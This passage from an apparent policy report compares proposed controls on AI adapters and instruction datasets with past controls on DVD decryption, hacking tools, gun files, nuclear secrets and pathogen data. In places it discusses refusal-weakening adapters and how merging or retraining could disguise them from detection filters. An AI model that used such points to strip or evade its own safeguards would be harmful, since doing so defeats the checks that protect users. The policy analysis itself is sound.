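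Encryption software also ran on any ordinary computer, so the government had nothing to control except the software itself. An adapter needs its base model, so a company that keeps the model on its own servers can decide which adapters to run. If the model's weights are openly available, the company can't control which adapters other people run with it.

The mathematics of strong encryption was already public, so researchers abroad wrote their own programs from journals and textbooks. The methods for training adapters are just as public, so controls on ordinary artifacts face the same difficulty. Datasets of unpublished facts, such as the results of a secret weapons test, are the exception. A control that keeps the first copy of such a dataset from getting out could work much better than the controls on encryption did.

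## Controls on other small files: DVD decryption, hacking tools and gun blueprints

After encryption programs, governments and companies tried to restrict other small files. Film studios sued to suppress a program that unlocked DVDs, the Wassenaar states agreed to control hacking tools, and several US states now restrict files for printing guns at home. Like an adapter, these files do nothing until a machine runs them, so a rule can apply to either the file or the machine.

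### The DVD program

Film studios scrambled their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and only licensed players had the keys. The keys were 40 bits long, short enough that US rules then let companies export products using them fairly easily. In September 1999, according to The IT Law Wiki, a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two other people reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the scrambling method and the keys. They used these to write DeCSS, a small program that saved an unscrambled copy of a film to a hard disk.

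The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans offering the public technology designed mainly to get round a lock on copyrighted work. They did not have to show that anyone had used DeCSS to copy a film. Eight of them sued Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine and had posted the program on its website. When a judge ordered him to take it down, he linked to other sites that had it, so the final injunction in *Universal v. Corley* barred him from knowingly linking to such sites as well as from posting DeCSS himself.

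Under the trial judge's fairly strict test, linking to the program was illegal only if the person knew it was on the linked site, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked in order to spread it. A similar test for artifacts would protect a search engine that indexes every adapter on the web, but not someone who keeps a list of links to banned ones.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the injunction in November 2001, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*. It accepted that programmers can communicate through code, but found that the law targeted what DeCSS made a computer do, not anything the code expressed.

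By then hundreds of websites had copies, and Corley argued that an order against him would be futile. This troubled the trial judge, who nevertheless reasoned that if wide copying were a defence, anyone who feared a lawsuit would be encouraged to get other people to post the file first. Under trade secret law, however, wide copying can defeat a claim. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against another man who had posted DeCSS, because so many people knew the method by then that it was probably no longer a secret.

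A rule on adapters would have to either lapse when a file is published or continue to apply. The EAR generally stops controlling a file once it is published, which is similar to how trade secret law works. The copyright statute applies however many copies exist, so people gain no legal advantage by posting a file quickly and widely.

Neither approach made the copies disappear. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a haiku. In 2001 two programmers at MIT shortened the unscrambling step to about 500 bytes. The programmer Phil Carmody found a 1,401-digit prime number that unpacks into source code for unscrambling DVDs. Free software that plays scrambled DVDs is still easy to find.

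But the law did keep such programs out of shops. A company called 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, lost in court and closed in 2004, and RealNetworks lost a similar case in 2009. This probably did little to stop piracy, because one person with DeCSS could unlock a film and share it with thousands of people who didn't need the program.

### A key of 16 bytes

The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a stronger system called AACS. In February 2007 a member of an online forum published a 16-byte key, 32 characters when written out, that helped to unlock every such disc then on sale. Anyone using it also needed a suitable program and some data from the disc.

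In April the body that licenses AACS sent websites letters demanding that they remove the key, citing the same US statute. The news site Digg complied, but its users reposted the key faster than staff could delete it, and Digg gave up trying on 1 May. Google listed about 9,400 pages containing the key that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. Most of the people who posted it probably had no interest in copying discs and would never have heard of the key without the letters.

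The key is 16 bytes long, and the TinyLoRA adapter is 26. Both are useless without other software, but the key was much harder to recreate because only one of 2¹²⁸ possible values was correct, and somebody had to extract it from a player. Many different sets of 13 numbers would presumably have the same effect as the adapter, and anyone with the base model and the training code can try to train one.

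The key was also easier to recognise than an adapter. A website could search for a single string, although people soon evaded such searches by singing the key or drawing it as coloured stripes. Two training runs can produce adapters with the same effect but different bytes, so a filter for one would miss the other even if nobody tried to disguise it.

Changing the keys on new discs was a better remedy than sending letters. The licensing body did this in May 2007, but a replacement key appeared online within about a week, and the old key still unlocked older discs. Apple's updates similarly made old adapters useless, but old adapters still work with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

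### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their control list. They were responding to companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, which sold governments tools for breaking into phones and computers. Some of these governments used the tools against journalists and dissidents.

Software meets the definition if its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. This describes spyware well, but it also describes much of the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

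The entry controls the systems and programs that generate, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company that sells a foreign police force a console for infecting phones is therefore exporting a controlled item, but a traveller carrying an infected laptop is not. Regulators could likewise control products built to generate adapters, such as a hypernetwork that generates refusal-weakening adapters on request, without controlling individual adapter files.

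The control on technology caused the most trouble. In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule that would have required a permit for exports to every country except Canada. It also set a presumption of denial for products that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. The Bureau received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of permits. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a permit to explain it to that company. A US firm might have needed one before two of its engineers could discuss an attack, if one of them was a foreign national.

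The control on hacking tools did some actual harm. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a 2015 hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the control. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

The United States shelved its draft rule and returned to the Wassenaar Arrangement to renegotiate the control. In December 2017 the member states agreed that the control on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure (working with the people responsible for fixing a flaw) or cyber incident response (exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack). They also exempted software that only delivers authorised updates. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted that year's changes to other parts of the list in 2018 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2018), but did not issue a rule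 on intrusion software until October 2021.

That rule came into force in March 2022. It nominally requires permits for most destinations but exempts most ordinary trade. It mainly restricts sales to certain governments, most sales to countries such as China and Russia, and any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission. Published hacking tools remain outside the EAR.

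Evidence on whether export controls limit spyware sales is mixed. Italy let Hacking Team export under a single broad permit, which it withdrew in 2016 after a leak exposed the company's customers. German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a permit. The group had already become insolvent after investigators moved to seize its money. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies its control lists. Its defence ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to several governments that abused it. In 2021, after a scandal over Pegasus, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37.

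The trade as a whole survived the controls. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted at least 74 governments that obtained commercial spyware or forensic tools between 2011 and 2023. Nobody knows how many would have obtained them without the controls. Individual cases suggest that a permit requirement can badly hurt a company when its government wants to enforce it, but achieves little when the government approves of the customers.

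The mistake in the 2015 draft is more relevant to adapters than the experience with spyware firms, because an adapter's maker has less to lose than such a firm. A rule against adapters "designed to weaken refusals" would also cover adapters that safety teams make to test a model's safeguards, so it would need exemptions like those of 2017. Regulators would then have to judge the purpose of each transfer, because the file looks the same whoever holds it.

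### Gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires one shot and has no serial number. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take them down because they might be technical data under ITAR. The company sued and lost its first appeals, and the Supreme Court denied its petition in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

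In 2018 the department settled and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states obtained a court order blocking it. Files for printing guns stayed under ITAR until 26 May 2021, when a later ruling took effect and control of many of them passed to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2021).

Under Commerce's general rule, posting the files would have taken them outside the EAR. The department had already written an exception, 15 CFR 734.7(c), for files posted online in a format such as G-code, the list of movements that a printer follows. In the eCFR text for August 2026, the file must be "ready for insertion" into a printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. It must also produce a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that US law generally treats as the gun, so the exception does not cover a file for a magazine. It also does not cover a design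 that the user still has to convert. Only the ready-to-print version needs a permit to be posted, a limit that the law firm Wiley also stresses in *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations*.

This wording stayed in place when gun policy changed. In 2024 Commerce tightened its firearms controls and added new category numbers to the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) undid nearly all of that tightening but kept the new numbers, and it did not amend the part of the regulations that contains 734.7(c).

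New Jersey went further in November 2018, making it a crime to distribute, "by any means, including the Internet", digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or a component. The ban covers distribution to anyone in the state who isn't registered or licensed as a manufacturer, and applies to design files as well as ready-to-print ones.

Defense Distributed challenged the ban and lost in the Third Circuit Court of Appeals on 12 February 2026. The company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) includes the full opinion. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". To tell the two apart, a court must consider the file's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates.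 The company had listed many types of file without explaining what each did, and had turned down a chance to add detail. The court therefore dismissed its claim without deciding whether gun files are speech.

People on both sides have overstated the ruling. The gun-control group Everytown Law reads it as confirming that the Constitution allows states to restrict such files. Edwards (2026), writing for a gun-rights site in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, says the court held that pure code is unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately describes a ruling that helps technology companies if they can show their code is expressive. The company petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on 10 August (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), and in September the Supreme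 Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October.

Most adapters would be unlikely to qualify for First Amendment protection under the Third Circuit's questions or the tests in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Readable datasets would have a better chance, but they could still be denied protection. The Third Circuit compared code with aeronautical charts, which other judges have treated as technical products even though they are full of information. A government could argue that a dataset is also a technical product if people only ever feed it to training software.

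The court also rejected the claim that "may be used" is too vague. Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question that a jury can decide. That question would be harder to answer for an adapter, because its effect depends on the base model. A clear law would have to name the base models or specify a test.

As with encryption, the rules have mainly constrained an identifiable company. Defense Distributed took its files down in July 2018, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards for a few months, and put them back online in 2020. It now screens visitors and refuses people abroad and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. But copies of the Liberator files had been circulating since 2013, and newer designs come from people who are harder to find. In 2020 a loose network of designers working under pseudonyms released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic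 gun meant for countries where ordinary gun parts are hard to buy. FGC-9s have since turned up in Europe and in Myanmar's civil war.

The available figures don't show whether the file rules reduced the number of printed guns. According to Fortune (2026), US police forces sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the count doesn't separate printed guns from those made from kits. In California, recoveries of privately made guns fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Restrictions on kits may explain much of that drop.

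### Printers that refuse

States have now begun to regulate the printer itself. News From The States counted six states that tightened their laws on printed or unserialised guns in 2026, and New York became the first to require what *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* calls blueprint blocking. A printer must refuse every job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or illegal gun parts. According to Fortune, the intended method is to compare each design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject those that are similar. A panel of experts must first set standards, and the requirement will not take effect before 2029.

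California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2047, by 30 votes to 10 in one chamber and 60 to 18 in the other (Stevenson, 2026, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*). The governor signed it on 26 September 2026. Its main requirement can't take effect until ASTM, a standards organisation, acts, and it exempts existing printers (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

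The trade press doubts that the detection can work. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) objects that many gun parts have the same shapes as harmless ones, and that a hand drill looks rather like a pistol. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the hypothetical example of a user who prints a gun part attached to a model elephant and then cuts it free. These critics have a stake in the industry, and nobody has yet tested a finished system. But the elephant example is hard to answer, because an algorithm strict enough to catch it would probably also reject many ordinary machine parts.

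### A rule for ready-to-use adapters

The exception in 734.7(c) could serve as a model for a rule on adapters. G-code is made for a particular type of printer, just as an adapter is made for a particular base model. A design file is more like a dataset, since people can convert it for many machines. A similar rule would require a permit to post a harmful adapter that is ready to load. It would apply only if the maker chose to post the adapter in that form.

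| What the maker posts | Ready to use? | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter in a standard format | Yes | Load it with the base model |
| Base model with the adapter merged in | Yes, but it is no longer an adapter | Load it |
| 26-byte adapter with instructions | Arguable | Rebuild the fixed matrices and apply the formula |
| Dataset with a training script | No | Train for minutes or hours |

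The last row shows the rule's weakness. A free program called a slicer converts a gun design to G-code, usually within minutes. Training an adapter takes longer and needs a suitable processor, but it still costs little, so makers could avoid the rule by publishing the dataset and script instead of the adapter.

A rule of this kind could still reduce casual use. 10a Labs' study of altered models suggests that many developers take whatever they can install with one command, and some would not bother with a training run. Large hosts could enforce the rule against standard formats without judging every dataset. But Commerce has no list of harmful model behaviours, and someone would have to write one before anybody could say which adapters needed a permit. Commerce could write 734.7(c) in one paragraph because it already had a list of controlled firearms.

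### A rule for the machine that runs them

The licence for the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts DVDs, required every maker of DVD players to protect the decryption keys. Most living-room players complied for years. The system failed because one poorly protected software player revealed how it worked, and after that any computer could be programmed to decrypt DVDs.

For an adapter, the equivalent of the printer is any computer that holds the base model and can run it. A developer can check adapters on its own servers, much as New York wants printers to check designs. On a private computer, the check would have to be in the software that runs the model. Much of that software is open source, so a user could delete the check or keep an older version. Old copies of software and model weights also don't wear out, unlike the existing printers that California exempted.

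New York's law also makes printer sellers responsible, and according to the Syracuse article, manufacturers will probably fit blocking technology to all their printers rather than build separate versions for two large states. A free model run on a general-purpose computer has no equivalent seller. A legislature could instead require makers of processors or operating systems to block harmful adapters, but those companies would have to distinguish them from every other file of numbers on the computer.

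Checking adapters against a library of known harmful ones would be even less reliable than checking gun designs against a library. A gun part must have roughly the right shape to work, but two adapters with the same effect can contain quite different numbers. Merging a harmful adapter with a harmless one, or with the base model, would also disguise it, as the elephant disguises the gun part.

Testing what each adapter does would avoid some of these problems, but even an accurate test could reject many harmless adapters. Suppose a test caught 95% of harmful adapters and wrongly rejected 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of the roughly 270,000 adapters on Hugging Face in February 2026 were harmful, the test would block 95 of them and about 2,700 harmless ones, so about 97% of the adapters it blocked would be harmless. People running models on their own computers could also switch the test off.

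## Controls on dangerous scientific data

The rules on DVD programs and gun files mainly address what a file makes a machine do. Governments have also tried to control information because of what people could learn from it. Such controls hardly depend on size, since one page can reveal a weapon design. They might therefore suit a small instruction dataset better than rules based on training computation.

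### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

US law treats data on nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in a new act in 1954. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 act as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and similar materials, and the use of those materials for energy, unless the government has declassified it.

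Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government does not have to show that it ever classified the information or that anyone leaked it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would be holding Restricted Data. Read literally, the definition would also cover an accurate design written by an AI model, and a dataset of such designs, however short.

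The government tested this theory in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

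Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979. It covered whatever the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data in the article, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*. Warren's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), accepts that some of the information was already scattered across public sources, but finds that none of them correctly described the American design. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. His example was a French team in the late 1930s that left a simple idea out of its equations for a chain reaction, an omission no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a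 year.

Warren also reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, someone could later correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be a nuclear war. But this argument would justify suppressing almost anything, provided the government could describe a large enough disaster.

The injunction lasted less than six months. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the defendants asked Warren to lift it on the grounds that the article's three key concepts were already public. A researcher had found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Warren refused. But Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, had described similar material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*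 printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day because an order against one magazine could no longer keep the material secret, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can suppress born-classified information.

Neither Morland nor Hansen had a security clearance. They worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb from public hints, as anyone with enough patience could have. Officials had kept the design out of print for more than 25 years, and in 1979 only five countries had hydrogen bombs, but the cost of the materials and factories probably did at least as much as secrecy to keep the number low. Few instruction datasets would be similarly expensive to use if secrecy failed.

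### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its results to *Nature*.

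That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US panel, made a non-binding recommendation that both journals leave out the details a reader would need to repeat the work. The recommendation set off a worldwide pause in such research, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*. The plan was to give the missing details to researchers with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for doing so. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 failed to find a workable one and favoured publishing both papers in full. In March the panel read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

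The Dutch government had binding authority because European Union export rules covered dangerous flu viruses and related technical data. Officials decided that Fouchier needed a permit to send his manuscript to *Science* in the United States. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he replied, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest and received the permit on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June, and Erasmus went to court to overturn the requirement.

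### What counts as basic research

Export rules generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and Erasmus relied on both exemptions. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that Fouchier argued his research was basic because he wanted to understand how H5N1 becomes transmissible between mammals. He also said that his methods were already well known.

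The EU regulation defined basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. Fouchier had weakened his case by saying the study would help with surveillance and vaccines. Most life scientists would have the same problem, since they usually have to promise practical benefits to get funding. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher whom Arms Control Law interviewed, wondered whether fundamental research still exists in the field.

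The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds in July 2015, without deciding whether the research was basic. Erasmus had received the permit it applied for, so it had nothing to appeal against, and the lower court should never have taken the case. The government told the lower house of parliament that the decision left the export control system in place. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who wanted to challenge the rule would now have to sue either before applying for a permit or after being refused one. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, calls the scope of the exemption contentious in both the United States and Europe.

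Makers of instruction datasets would find it even harder to claim this exemption, because they usually build them to teach a model to do something. But a dataset built to study why models become misaligned might qualify.

The Dutch approach also avoids a weakness of the EAR, under which anyone may post most controlled files online. In the Dutch government's view, data isn't in the public domain until somebody publishes it, so the first publication can need a permit. If other countries did the same, they could control a listed dataset before its release. But they would also have to review scientific papers before publication, and the Dutch were not ready for that. Dutch ministers acknowledged in a 2012 letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, that they had no policy covering research with possible military or terrorist uses through all its stages, from application to publication.

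### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some developers of AI models for biology have voluntarily left data out of training. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained without viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses. In later tests, fine-tuning Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out restored some of the missing ability.

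The developers had kept the data out of their models, but it was still in public databases. Leaving data out of an open-weight model's training is therefore a weak safeguard if anyone can download that data.

### Graded access to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that governments should control the most dangerous data before it becomes public. Their proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. They presented it at a workshop in 2025 and published a version in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The table simplifies their definitions of the levels.

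| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
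| 4 | How such traits could exceed those of known natural strains, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Most biological data would be at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Hospitals and universities already use such systems for health records, though not for training large AI models.

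The environment would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. This restriction should cover adapters, which are also weights. Otherwise a researcher could train an adapter on the data and leave with much of the data's content in a file of a few megabytes.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both privately funded and government-funded scientists. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues include the deadline and a right of appeal because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer requests for human genetic data, and researchers have found some of their decisions arbitrary.

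The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, has proposed a related scheme in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which would grade access to the models rather than the data. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across systems that do not work together. His plan might make data easier for some researchers to use.

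Advocates of open science worry that access controls would delay research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, points out that the proposal might have restricted much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus. Studies of how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies were valuable in 2020, and they produced the kind of data that the proposal's upper levels cover.

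Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This only partly answers the objection, because somebody first has to recognise the outbreak, and researchers also need data on related viruses. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines, for example, drew on earlier research into the coronavirus that causes MERS. Graded access would also go against US science policy, which encourages federally funded researchers to put their data in open repositories. But according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), federal guidance already allows exceptions for privacy and for sensitive data, so a biosecurity exception would not be a complete break with that policy.

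The levels may also not cover the right data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs experimental measurements of what a virus does, and that it can learn much less from the genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread. If that approach keeps improving, restricting new measurements will matter less, because a great many sequences are already public.

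### A rule that counts people

The US Department of Justice's rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect in April 2025. It aims to stop six countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) from buying information about Americans that they could use for blackmail or spying. The rule sets a threshold for each kind of data.

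| Kind of data | Covered if it describes more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological measurements, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The thresholds are totals over 12 months for dealings between the same two parties, and they apply even if names are removed or the files are encrypted. Healthcare Law Insights (2026), a law firm's blog, still listed the same thresholds for health and genomic data in March 2026. Above these thresholds, Americans may not sell or license the data to those countries or to people and companies tied to them. They may still hire suppliers or staff with such ties if they meet security requirements, but not for work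 that gives access to genomes and similar biological data.

File size doesn't affect whether a dataset is above the threshold. Ninety human genomes, stored at two bits per letter, take up about 70 GB and are below it, while a spreadsheet with 200 bytes of health data on each of 10,001 patients takes up 2 MB and is above it. Ignoring file size makes sense for privacy, because the harm grows roughly with the number of people exposed.

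The rule also covers some models. In one of its examples, the US subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data when prompted. The subsidiary would break the rule by knowingly licensing the chatbot to its parent company. The same reasoning should apply to an adapter. By Tan and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B could store up to about 1 MB, enough for roughly 100 bytes on each of 10,000 people.

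The department expects the rule to cost about $459 million a year and to affect some 4,500 firms. Those firms are established businesses that sell data or deal with foreign partners, so investigators can find them and audit their records. The rule does not try to stop theft. It exempts personal data already lawfully available in open repositories, as well as data that isn't about individuals, such as a dataset on viruses.

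### A thousand examples

Data controls are most likely to work when few people hold the data, when it is expensive to reproduce and when nobody has published it. For decades, few people held hydrogen bomb designs, but outsiders could deduce the key ideas with few resources. The H5N1 results were harder to reproduce because doing so required a high-security laboratory and live animals, and the dispute over them delayed their publication by several months. The viral sequences left out of Evo 2's training data had already been published.

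How well a control would work on a dataset of 1,000 instruction examples depends on what the examples contain.

| What the examples contain | Few holders? | Expensive to reproduce? | Unpublished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | No, many people can write them | No | Similar sets are public |
| Hard questions answered by an AI model, as in s1K | Only before release | No, if the model remains available | Only before release |
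| Results of unpublished laboratory experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most instruction datasets resemble the first two rows. A permit rule might delay a dataset's release, but it could not stop other people from cheaply making a similar one.

Datasets like those in the last row are rarer, and controlling them could achieve much more. Good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies report. But a thousand records would fit in an email, so controls would have to start in the laboratory, before anyone sends out the first copy.

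Defining such data by quantity, as the Justice Department does, would also be risky. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the board's rules could consider the amount of data, which would keep small, harmless experiments out of the system. But a model trained on the 1,000 questions in s1K learned nearly as much as one trained on the 59,000 they came from. If the same holds for laboratory data, someone could pick the thousand most useful results from a controlled collection and produce a dataset small enough to escape the rule but almost as dangerous as the full collection.

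## Licence terms and legal duties for people who modify models

Export controls and data rules bind people whether or not they have agreed to them, but someone who downloads a model usually encounters its licence terms first. A developer can write almost anything into these private terms, but only the developer or another rights holder can enforce them. The state imposes legal duties and issues permits, and it can enforce both itself.

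### What the terms require

A modified model can inherit terms from both its base model and its training data. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines speech models for Central Kurdish that researchers fine-tuned from F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code has the permissive MIT licence, but its weights are for non-commercial use only, and the Kurdish recordings came from audiobooks with their own conditions. The researchers could not relax these inherited terms, and they did not explain in their release which condition came from which source.

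Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone modify the model and use it for any purpose, provided that copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Responsible AI licences also allow access and modification but forbid certain harmful uses, as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains. Meta and Google put similar restrictions in licences for their Llama and Gemma models.

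These restrictions mostly list forbidden purposes. OpenRAIL-M, a widely used responsible AI licence, forbids uses including exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others, and giving medical advice. Some company policies apply directly to artifacts that weaken a model's refusals. Google's Gemma policy forbids circumventing safety filters, and Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids deliberately removing safety measures.

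The licence terms are meant to cover adapters by defining derivatives broadly and requiring people who share them to pass the terms on. Laufer and colleagues quote the Gemma licence, which requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to give recipients "a copy of this Agreement". Derivatives include modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and other models trained on its answers to perform similarly. An adapter for Gemma almost certainly fits that definition. The licence excludes outputs, so a dataset of Gemma's answers is not a derivative, but a model trained on that dataset to imitate Gemma is.

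Most popular models have no such restrictions to pass on. Longpre and colleagues measured the share of Hugging Face downloads under each kind of terms in 2025:

| Terms | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Open use | 55.1% |
| No documented licence | 31.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 9.7% |
| Attribution required | 3.0% |

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found permissive licences on 61.4% and use policies on 21.2%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' pages and licences don't mention it. Most Qwen models have the Apache licence, which lets people use them without accepting any such policy.

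### Whether copyright protects weights

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including a stranger who has never seen the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. But a developer can use this rule only if copyright protects the file.

Copyright may not protect weights, because US law requires a human author. Training software calculates weights, whereas programmers write source code, and the compiled program shares that code's protection. Developers choose the training data and settings, but it is doubtful that choosing the inputs to a calculation makes them authors of its result. Chae and colleagues report that there is no settled precedent and consider weights less likely than source code to qualify. The 13 numbers in a TinyLoRA adapter would be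 even less likely to qualify.

Someone who shares an adapter has a further defence. An ordinary LoRA file contains none of the base model's weights, so sharing it does not copy them. Two US cases on video games had opposite outcomes. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit allowed a device that altered Nintendo games during play, because the device did not incorporate the games in any lasting form. In 1998 the same court ruled against a company that sold extra levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, but the court regarded them as unauthorised sequels to its story. An adapter contains no story, so the Nintendo case seems closer. A merged model is different because it contains an altered version of the base weights.

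### Contracts and strangers

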